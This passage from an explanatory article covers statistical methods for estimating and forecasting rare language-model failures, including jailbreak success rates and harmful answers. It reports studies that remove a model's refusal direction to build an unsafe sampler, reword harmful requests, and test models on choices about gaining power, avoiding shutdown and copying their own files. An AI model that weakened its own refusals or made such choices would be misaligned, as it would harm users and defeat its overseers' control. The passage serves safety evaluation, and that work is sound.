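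Measuring the failure rate takes even more queries than putting an upper limit on it. After n queries, the relative standard error for a failure rate f is about 1/√(nf), so measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes ten million queries.

The rule of three does not give the probability that the model will go on passing. That requires a prior, which is a distribution of belief about f before the test. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and after n clean answers the density of f is (n + 1)(1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that m further queries are all clean is the average of (1 − f)ᵐ over this density:

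P(next m clean) = ∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − f)ⁿ⁺ᵐ df = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean answers, the chance that the next 1,000 are also clean is only 50%.

| Clean answers so far | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that the next million are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 75% |

The uniform prior is pessimistic, since it gives even odds that the model fails on more than half of all queries. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 1. It raises the 50% above to 71%, and the 0.1% in the first row to about 3%. A forecast for far more queries than were tested therefore depends heavily on what the tester believed beforehand.

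Both calculations also assume independent queries. A thousand rewordings of ten questions are worth much less than a thousand separate draws.

### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling can reduce the number of queries needed. The tester deliberately draws more of the queries that are likely to fail, then gives each failure a smaller weight to make up for it. The failure rate is the sum of D(x) · p(x), each query's frequency times its elicitation probability. If G(x) is how often the tester draws x, then multiplying and dividing by G(x) changes nothing:

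f = Σₓ D(x) · p(x) = Σₓ G(x) · [D(x)/G(x)] · p(x)

The right-hand side is an average over queries drawn from G, in which each failure counts as D(x)/G(x) instead of 1. With N draws, the estimate is

f̂ = (1/N) · Σᵢ yᵢ · D(xᵢ)/G(xᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if the model fails on the i-th query and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one kind of query makes up 0.1% of traffic, and the model fails on 10% of those queries and on nothing else. The failure rate is 0.01%, so a test of 10,000 ordinary queries finds one failure on average and often none. If the tester instead makes half of the 10,000 queries of this kind, about 500 fail. Each failure is weighted by this kind's share of traffic divided by its share of the test, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.01%. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate. The same precision would take around five million ordinary queries.

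The saving depends on drawing more of the queries that cause most failures in use, which may not be the ones the model fails most often. The letter puzzles in the earlier example had a failure rate of 78% but were so rare that they caused only about 7% of all failures. A test in which half the queries were puzzles would measure the overall rate less precisely than an ordinary test of the same size, because it would include fewer of the queries that cause the other 93% of failures.

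If every query either always failed or always passed, the best G would contain only failing queries, in proportion to how often they occur. Every weight would then equal f, so a single draw would give f exactly. To build this G, a tester would need to know all the failures already. In practice, testers using importance sampling try to approximate it from a limited number of failures.

### Learning which queries fail

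*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* does this for nine grade-school mathematics problems with blanks for names, objects and numbers. Filling in the blanks gives about 100,000 equally likely versions of each problem. The researchers found that failures cluster on a few values. In one problem, someone juggles a number of balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of the open model gpt-oss-20b's failures on this problem occurred when the fraction was 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. In one version, the model had to calculate 2/7 of 84, which is 24, but it answered 12.

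Other models' errors were concentrated on different inputs. On a recipe problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors came when the ratio contained one cup of water, because the model tended to convert cups into spoonfuls for no reason. On a harvest problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors came when a field had an area of 35.

The researchers used the cross-entropy method to find such values automatically. Their version has these steps:

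1. **Start evenly.** Give every value of every blank the same probability.
2. **Draw and test.** Fill in the blanks at random with the current probabilities, run the model on N problems and mark the answers.
3. **Count the failures by value.** Weight each failing problem by D(x)/G(x), using the current G. For each blank, add up the weights of the failures that contain a given value, and divide by the total weight of all failures.
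4. **Move part of the way.** Make the new probabilities 10% of these shares plus 90% of the old probabilities. If there were no failures, change nothing.
5. **Repeat** for ten rounds.
6. **Mix in the original distribution.** Draw a share λ of the final queries from D, so that no weight can exceed 1/λ.
7. **Estimate the failure rate** with the weighted formula above, together with a confidence interval.

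If 80% of failures involve the fraction 2/7, the probability of drawing 2/7 rises from 3% to about 11% in the first round and to about 53% after ten. The weights in step 3 correct for later rounds drawing 2/7 far more often than the original distribution does. Without them, the program would count the extra failures that result from drawing 2/7 more often as further evidence that 2/7 causes failures.

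The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the harvest problem. This was an outlier: with λ = 0.1, the median saving over 52 combinations of model, problem and number of votes was just under 3, and in a few cases there was no saving. Each vote is one of the model's answers to the same problem, and the researchers count a failure if the majority answer is wrong. Voting removes random slips and leaves the errors that a model makes repeatedly, which cluster more. With 4 votes instead of 16, the saving for the same model and problem was only 6%.

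Learning the sampler took between 5,000 and a million queries. The savings account for these queries: the researchers reuse them in the final estimate and count either the learning queries or the total needed for the estimate, whichever is larger. But they count a query once even if the model answers it 16 times. They also report the best result over several round sizes, and only for settings where the confidence intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't select results this way and should expect a smaller saving.

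The method also needs at least one failure to start from. If a model fails on one problem in 100,000 and each of the ten rounds has 1,000 problems, there is a 90% chance that the program finds no failures to learn from. The researchers found no failures for several combinations and report an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate, based on a million draws. Those draws reuse stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so they are weaker evidence than a million fresh answers would be.

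The method is also limited because the program learns each blank separately. If a model fails only when two particular numbers occur together, the program will raise the probability of both numbers but still draw many problems that contain only one of them. Users' queries also rarely come as templates with blanks, so a tester has to find another way to describe them before the method can learn which ones fail.

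### Sampling answers from an altered model

Some failures are rare answers to a query the tester already has. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had five small open models answer 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email to obtain someone's bank details. The requests used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. The researchers took the most likely answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

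| Model | Requests with a harmful top answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. At first, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more. The right-hand column is very sensitive to grader error. If a grader wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model.

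Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers. They build an unsafe version of the model, sample answers y from it, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely it is under the original model:

p̂(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x)/Q(yᵢ | x)

Here P is the original model, Q is the unsafe one, k is the number of answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The tester can compute an answer's probability under each model by multiplying its token probabilities.

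Suppose the original model starts its answer to some request with "Sure" once in 10,000 times and otherwise refuses, while the unsafe version starts with "Sure" half the time. After that word the two behave identically, and 80% of the answers that start with it are harmful. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 200 are harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 200 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.008%. This matches the original model's true failure rate, which is 80% of 0.01%. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would almost certainly have produced no failures.

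The researchers make the unsafe version without retraining. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and the average difference gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction from the activity makes the model refuse less. Two adjustments keep the unsafe version close to the original. One mixes the two models' probabilities at every token. The other returns to the original model after the first few tokens, so later tokens have the same probability under both models and don't affect the weight.

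The researchers use another form of the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of these changes on 10% of the requests, then apply one unsafe version to all the requests. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. On leading questions that invited flattery or made-up facts, the reduction was greatest where bad answers were rarest.

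The comparison excluded requests that produced no failures in 10,000 ordinary answers. So the method's accuracy is untested for probabilities far below one in 10,000, although it produces estimates as low as five in a trillion.

The same estimates show that rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was five in a trillion. For a version about ways to "belittle" someone, it was 0.15%. The researchers also checked 100 of the requests by ordinary sampling, with 100 answers each. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

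An elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording, so a tester who wants a failure rate has to average the estimates over the wordings that people use. The tester can also use estimates for many queries in the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates to larger deployments using extreme value theory.

### Missed failures and unstable weights

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, provided that G can draw every query or answer that might fail. But a tester usually does only one run, and a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a model has a second kind of failure, with a rate of 0.01%, that the sampler has not learned to find. The tester draws 10% of 10,000 queries from the original distribution as a precaution. In about nine runs out of ten, none of these queries triggers the second kind of failure, and the estimate leaves it out. In the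 other runs it usually appears once, with a weight of 10, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, ten times the true rate of that failure.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage and explains why it is severe for text. Even GPT-2, a small model, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. The same failure can take many forms, and a sampler may find one easy form and concentrate on it. The weights are also products over tokens, so small differences multiply. If the original and altered models differ by 5% in the same direction at every token, the weight of a 200-token answer changes by a factor of about 17,000.

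A common check on the weights wᵢ of the failures is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If a test finds 200 failures and one has as much weight as the other 199 together, the effective sample size is only about four equally weighted failures. A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one can't rule out under-coverage, because the formula includes only the failures the test found.

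Reichherzer and colleagues found large errors of this kind. Their method compares a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then reverses the change and pushes the probabilities past where they were before the training. This makes the failure common enough to count. In the example with the secret keys, 124 of 1,024 answers then failed. The researchers used these failures to estimate the trained model's failure rate in two ways. One was to reweight them, and the other was to estimate how fast the failure rate changes as the probabilities shift and extend that trend back to the trained model. Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions, where the failure takes only one form. For longer functions with several forms of failure, it was sometimes far off, and the trend was safer. In 37 of 41 test cases, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the rate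 from direct counting. A weakness of the trend is that it assumes the failure rate keeps changing at the same pace where nobody has measured it.

Yang and colleagues try to prevent under-coverage by retraining the sampler. They adjust a copy of the model to make the rare event more likely, and hold it closer to the original whenever the effective sample size falls. Their method needs no initial examples of the failure, whereas Angell and colleagues use examples of harmful answers to choose their settings. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included, for events in which particular tokens appear with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. These events are much easier to define and check than harmful behaviour, and the largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters. Estimates could still be off by a factor of ten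 or more.

### Estimating without finding a failure

All the methods so far need to find some failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ask whether a tester could estimate the failure rate from a model's internal activity without finding any failures. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns any input into a string that looks random. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen string, but the string's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash's outputs as random.

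Wu and Hilton used models with one to four layers and queries made of independently drawn tokens. The rare event is that the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. They picked tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion queries, according to a count over 4.3 billion queries. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

Of the methods that don't need to find a query that triggers the event, the most successful splits the model's final internal activity on each query into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from every query with the second part from every other, so 65,536 queries give 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. In the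 tests, two importance sampling methods that search for triggering queries did better.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this ranking depends on how the errors are scored. The importance sampling methods often find no triggering query for the rarest tokens, so their estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. The method that combines parts avoids zeros but overestimates the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

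Parulekar and Liu add a method that moves through the space of possible internal activity in stages toward the target token. It has less bias, but its errors vary more from token to token. It does best in most cases when overestimates and underestimates count about equally. If underestimates count much more, the method that combines parts does better because it tends to overestimate, which a tester looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer.

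The benchmark's "true" values are themselves imprecise for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion queries, which gives a standard error of about 48% of the estimate. Neither paper tests large models or failures longer than one token, and it is unclear whether the methods would work in those cases.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

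Subset simulation breaks a rare event into several more common ones. Engineers have long used it to estimate how likely a structure is to fail, and *SCARCE* (2026) applies it to the chance that some user in a population gets round a model's safety training. It needs a score for how close each answer comes to the failure. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, and Fₘ is the failure itself, then

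P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

Three steps with a probability of 10% each thus reach an event with a probability of 0.1%.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this in a program called RareTrap. It needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models behind an API. One failure they study is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The program sends 1,000 queries and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It then makes small random changes to these queries, accepting a change only if the new answer is at least as long as the shortest of the 100. This takes 900 more queries and gives a new set of 1,000. The program repeats this until at least a tenth of the answers reach 20,000 tokens.

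For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the first three thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 0.0335%. The run used 3,700 queries, and ordinary sampling with that many would have found about one failure. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort had an estimated rate of 1.3%. In nearly all of its failures, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, so the user would have received no answer.

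Eshra and colleagues warn against reading these results as rates in deployment. Each query is a string of 40 tokens that the program picks by turning random numbers into points in a language model's map of its vocabulary. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial queries with its safety filter. The choice of model for this map can change the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the share of answers longer than 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with its own map and 0.93% with that of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the same map when comparing models.

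In four cases, the program's average estimates agreed with direct counts from ordinary sampling. These checks did not test its accuracy for much rarer failures. The commercial models sampled their answers at random, so a query may have survived a stage because of one unusually long answer.

The method works well for length because there are many steps between a short answer and an endless one. There are no such steps between a correct date of birth and a wrong one. Small changes can also miss a separate group of failures. A related method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) edits the answer to a fixed query step by step. When Yang and colleagues tested it, it found no failures for events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

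*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works in stages while the model is writing an answer. From time to time, testers use the model's internal activity to pick out the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in failure, and move more of the sampling to those. They sample only from the original model, so they don't have to build an unsafe version, but they could still miss failures that give no early sign.

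### Choosing a method

The choice of measurement method depends on what the tester can access and on whether the failures come from rare queries or from rare answers to ordinary queries.

| What is rare | Access needed | Method | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | Answers only | Ordinary sampling and the rule of three | Takes about 3/f clean answers |
| Queries with particular values | Answers only | Cross-entropy method | Missing values that never failed in an early round |
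| Bad answers to a given query | The model's weights | Altered model with reweighting | Missing other forms of the failure; one wording only |
| Extreme cases of something measurable, such as length | Answers only | Subset simulation | Artificial queries; no route to isolated failures |
| One particular next token, in a very small model | Internal activity | Combining parts of the activity | Estimates that are too high; untested on large models |

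Developers and people who test open models can use any of these methods. Outside testers of a commercial model usually have to choose among the three that need only its answers.

A tester with access to the weights can cover both kinds of rarity by drawing queries from the real distribution D, estimating the elicitation probability of each with an altered model, and averaging the results. If the tester instead draws from a distribution G that favors queries likely to fail, each estimate needs a second weight, D(x)/G(x). The average can still miss a very rare kind of query, because the tester has to draw a query before estimating its elicitation probability.

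An ordinary random sample is also worth part of the budget, because it covers failures that the sampler cannot find. If 30,000 random queries produce no failures, the total failure rate is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. If importance sampling then gives an estimate of 0.0002%, the tester can report that as the rate of the known failures and 0.01% as the upper limit on the rate of all failures.

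## Forecasting failures in a deployment far larger than the test

A developer can't use an upper limit on the failure rate to predict how bad the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. Jones and colleagues can forecast the worst query from a test of 100 to 1,000 queries, even if the model passed all of them, because a query's elicitation probability holds more information than a single pass or fail.

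### What a passed test can still reveal

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 test queries once and pass them all. The tester then measures the elicitation probability of every query, by sampling many answers or by using the model's token probabilities. The first model has no query with a probability above one in a million, while the second has ten above 0.1%, including one above 1%. The second model is closer to failing, and a larger sample of similar queries would probably contain some with even higher probabilities.

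The highest probabilities matter most because the expected number of failures is the sum of the queries' elicitation probabilities. A query at 10% adds as much to this sum as 10,000 queries at 0.001%.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues use Q(n) as their forecast of the worst-query risk in a deployment of n queries. Each query has a 1/n chance of exceeding Q(n), so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63%. Q(n) is therefore a typical value for the worst query, not an upper limit.

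### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Elicitation probabilities range over many orders of magnitude but can't exceed 1. The method converts each one into a score that has no upper or lower limit:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, 1% has −1.53, 50% has 0.37 and 99% has 4.60. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The forecast rests on the assumption that, among the highest scores,

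log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.

This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. If the highest of many independent draws settles into a stable pattern at all, after rescaling, it must follow one of three types of distribution. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes the matching tails as heavy (Fréchet), exponential (Gumbel) and bounded (Weibull). Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, and so call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

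S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

when ψ is large, because 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

The theory does not require elicitation scores to be of this type. Jones and colleagues support the choice by analogy with model training, where the logarithm of prediction error falls along a roughly straight line as computing power increases. Picking the best of n queries, like training, is a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the case for it depends on the experiments.

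The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate p for each of the m test queries and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate S for the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line to log S against ψ by least squares, which gives a and b.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score.

Since log(1/n) = −log n, the last step gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and converting the score back to a probability gives

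−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor, 10^(1/a), which is less than 1.

### A worked example

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. Between these two thresholds, −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The forecast is based on the assumption that −log p falls by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer.

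| One query in | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.40 | 67% |

If the same line described all queries, the overall failure rate would be about 0.007%, and the top 1% of queries would account for nearly three quarters of the failures. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would find no failures 93% of the time, but a deployment of 100,000 queries would almost certainly produce at least one failure.

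The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the test results. If the 1-in-1,000 value were 2% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 13% to 29%. If it were 0.5%, the forecast would fall to 4%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

The same line gives the other two measures of risk. The behaviour frequency is 1/n, where n is the value at which Q(n) equals the chosen threshold. In the example, Q(n) reaches 50% at an n of about 47 million, so about one query in 47 million would produce the failure at least half the time. To estimate the aggregate risk, a program draws n elicitation probabilities at random, using the measured values for ordinary queries and the line for those rarer than 1 in m. It then calculates the chance of at least one failure.

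### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information and on choices that a developer would not want a model to make.

The dangerous information concerned 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers removed any that already contained the answer's key term. They divided the rest into small test sets and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They then made forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both.

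In most of these forecasts, a failure meant that the model produced one fixed sentence containing harmful information, or the key term in that sentence. The researchers could compute the probability of either in a single run of the model, but that probability excludes answers that give the same information in other words. So they also sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key term. Angell and colleagues criticise the use of fixed sentences, and their estimates of elicitation probability, which take less compute, could replace them.

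The unwanted choices were answers to 107 multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own files elsewhere. Here the 100,000 varied inputs were system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The elicitation probability was the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the unwanted option.

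As a baseline, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores and used it to predict the highest one. They call this the log-normal method. In the table, an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten, and an error of 2 means a factor of 100.

| Failure | Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harmful sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
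| Fixed harmful sentence | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Key term in that sentence | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Key term in sampled answers | Worst-query risk | 0.17 | not available |
| Unwanted choice | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Unwanted choice | Behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For the fixed sentences, 72% of worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, since the average error across all the forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude. For forecasts from 900 test queries to a deployment of 90,000, the share within a factor of ten was 86%. The misses matter less than they seem to, because the probability of any exact sentence is tiny and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. Jones and colleagues do not report the share within a factor of ten for the other tasks, but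 the average errors imply that at most 17% of the forecasts from sampled answers, and 6% of those for unwanted choices, were off by more than that.

Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method was too low in 34% of worst-query forecasts for the fixed sentences and 24% for the multiple-choice questions. The log-normal method was too low in 72% and about 90%, respectively. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) should be lower than the worst query in about 63% of deployments, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to forecast too much risk.

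Forecasts are most useful when the test has found no serious failure. In some of the tests with sampled answers, no test query exceeded 50% but at least one deployment query did. The method predicted this in 75% of such cases, though that figure doesn't account for false alarms. Its average absolute error in these cases was 0.16, compared with 0.57 for assuming that the worst deployment query would be like the worst test query. For unwanted choices, the method's advantage was smaller when no test prompt had exceeded 50%, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method. The two methods did about equally well on averages over ten questions.

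Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate. For deployments of 10,000 queries, the average error for the fixed sentences fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000. Forecasting for a larger deployment did not clearly increase the error, which was 1.21 for deployments of 90,000 with 1,000 test queries. But no deployment was more than about 1,000 times the size of its test, because the researchers had to measure the true values to check the forecasts. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the method works at that scale. The last row of the worked example is therefore much less reliable than the rows for 10,000 and 100,000.

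### Where the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the most detailed criticism in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, where they derive the sources of the forecast's errors mathematically. Part of the error comes from chance variation in the ten highest scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. In one calculation, with a perfectly straight tail, a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, the average forecast equals the worst score expected from a deployment 2.7 times as large. They derive corrections that remove this bias, but a single forecast can still be far off.

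The forecast is also wrong if scores in the tail stop following the straight line. The formula has no ceiling below 100%, so it implies that in a large enough deployment some query will make the model fail almost every time. If no query can raise the probability of a particular failure above 5%, say, the forecast will eventually be much too high. If the scores rise faster than the line, the forecast will be too low.

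The most dangerous case is a rare kind of query that is missing from the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the line describes only the other queries, and the results contain no sign of the trick. Jones and colleagues compare their method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements near the surface. But many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, and shallow measurements would miss it.

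The misuse experiments were probably an easy case in this respect, because one model wrote all the queries from the same instructions. Schwarzer and Niekum used real messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all 11 open models they tested, the forecasts were too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true worst-query risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

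These figures come from tests of only 44 messages, so the line was fitted to almost a quarter of each test instead of its extreme end. Larger tests still produced errors. On a broader set of flagged messages with a similar score, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test messages and too high with 25,000, so the direction of the error is hard to know in advance.

Testers can check for some of these problems by fitting the line to the 20 or 50 highest scores as well as the top ten, and seeing whether the forecast changes much. They can also make a forecast from a small part of the test and compare it with the results on the rest. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* proposes choosing such checks before seeing the data, including whether the curve fits and whether its shape stays stable when the cut-off for the tail moves. None of these checks can reveal a kind of query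 that the test doesn't contain.

Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result for a related method. They used 30% of their reworded harmful requests as a test and predicted the worst-query risk among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The predictions were close to the true values, but the deployment was only a little over twice as large as the test. Because the split was random, rewordings of the same request usually appeared in both sets.

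### Different queries and persistent attackers

All these forecasts assume that queries after release will come from the same distribution as the test queries. But users' queries change over time, and attackers change theirs on purpose. Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the power law may reflect how much the prompts in a dataset vary in harmfulness more than how a model's answers vary in a given situation. If so, the line could change with the mix of queries even if the model stayed the same.

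Schwarzer and Niekum measured how forecast error changes when the attacks in deployment differ from those in the test, using a game where a small model has to keep a password secret. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 60 when the test and deployment contained the same mix of attacks, and by a factor of about 5,000 when the test contained only the mildest attacks and the deployment only the others. They also prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst queries. For example, adding two dangerous queries to every n hardly changes the average but can completely change the worst of n.

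A developer can allow for a limited increase in high-scoring queries after release by forecasting for a larger deployment. If these queries will be at most ten times as common, the forecast should be for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 13% to 26%. The factor of ten is hard to justify, especially when attackers learn from each refusal.

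An attacker may also keep trying the same request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this case with a beta distribution, which describes how the chance of success per attempt varies between harmful requests. If its parameters are α and β, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. With α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, the average attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and 100 attempts succeed on about 43% of requests. If every request had a chance of exactly 1%, the figure would be 63%. The difference arises because some requests almost never succeed however often the attacker tries. This model covers persistence, but an attacker who improves the wording after each failure could do better than it predicts.

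### Training a model to fail predictably

Developers can also train a model to make its failures easier to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly divided training queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, then trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. To stop the model from becoming predictable by failing more often, they blocked changes that would raise the risk of failure on an individual query. In the password game, this cut the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

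The first attempt on the WildChat messages improved the forecasts, but the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the risk score covered only the first token of a reply. Training against a score can also teach a model to fail in ways that the score doesn't measure. The researchers checked for this in the password game by sampling longer answers and found no leaks after training.

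### Deciding where to test and how long to run

Forecasts can help a tester choose which model should write the test queries. Suppose a cheap model wrote the queries in the worked example, and a better model costs ten times as much per query. The forecast worst-query risk is about 10% for 50,000 queries from the cheap model and 3% for 5,000. The money for 50,000 cheap queries buys 5,000 from the better model, which is worth using only if its forecast for 5,000 queries is above 10%.

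Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the cheap model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expensive one, in 223 combinations of budget, price and test size. The forecasts picked the better choice 63% of the time, a modest gain over the 54% for always picking the model that won more often. A wrong choice does little harm when the two models would do about equally well, and when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

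They also suggest using the method to monitor a model after release. The developer would keep measuring the elicitation probabilities of incoming queries, update the line, and estimate how long the model can run before the worst-query risk passes a chosen limit. In the worked example, at a million queries a day, the risk would reach 50% after 47 days but 10% after little more than an hour. Regular updates would measure more of the tail, so the forecast would extrapolate less far. They would also include new kinds of query, but only after users had begun to send them.

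## Searching for adversarial queries and training on what is found

Forecasts based on sampled queries stop working when someone chooses queries to cause a failure. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions only if five words in a request each take one particular value out of 10,000. Choosing those words at random would produce the right combination once in 10²⁰ tries on average. At a billion such requests a day, the first failure would take about 270 million years on average. But an attacker who can see a score that improves with each correct word can find the words one at a time, in at most 50,000 tries.

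The failure rate depends on how common the failing queries are, but the number of queries an attacker has to try also depends on whether anything guides the search towards them. If the score changes only when all five words are right, the attacker does no better than the random tester.

### Why some query is likely to work

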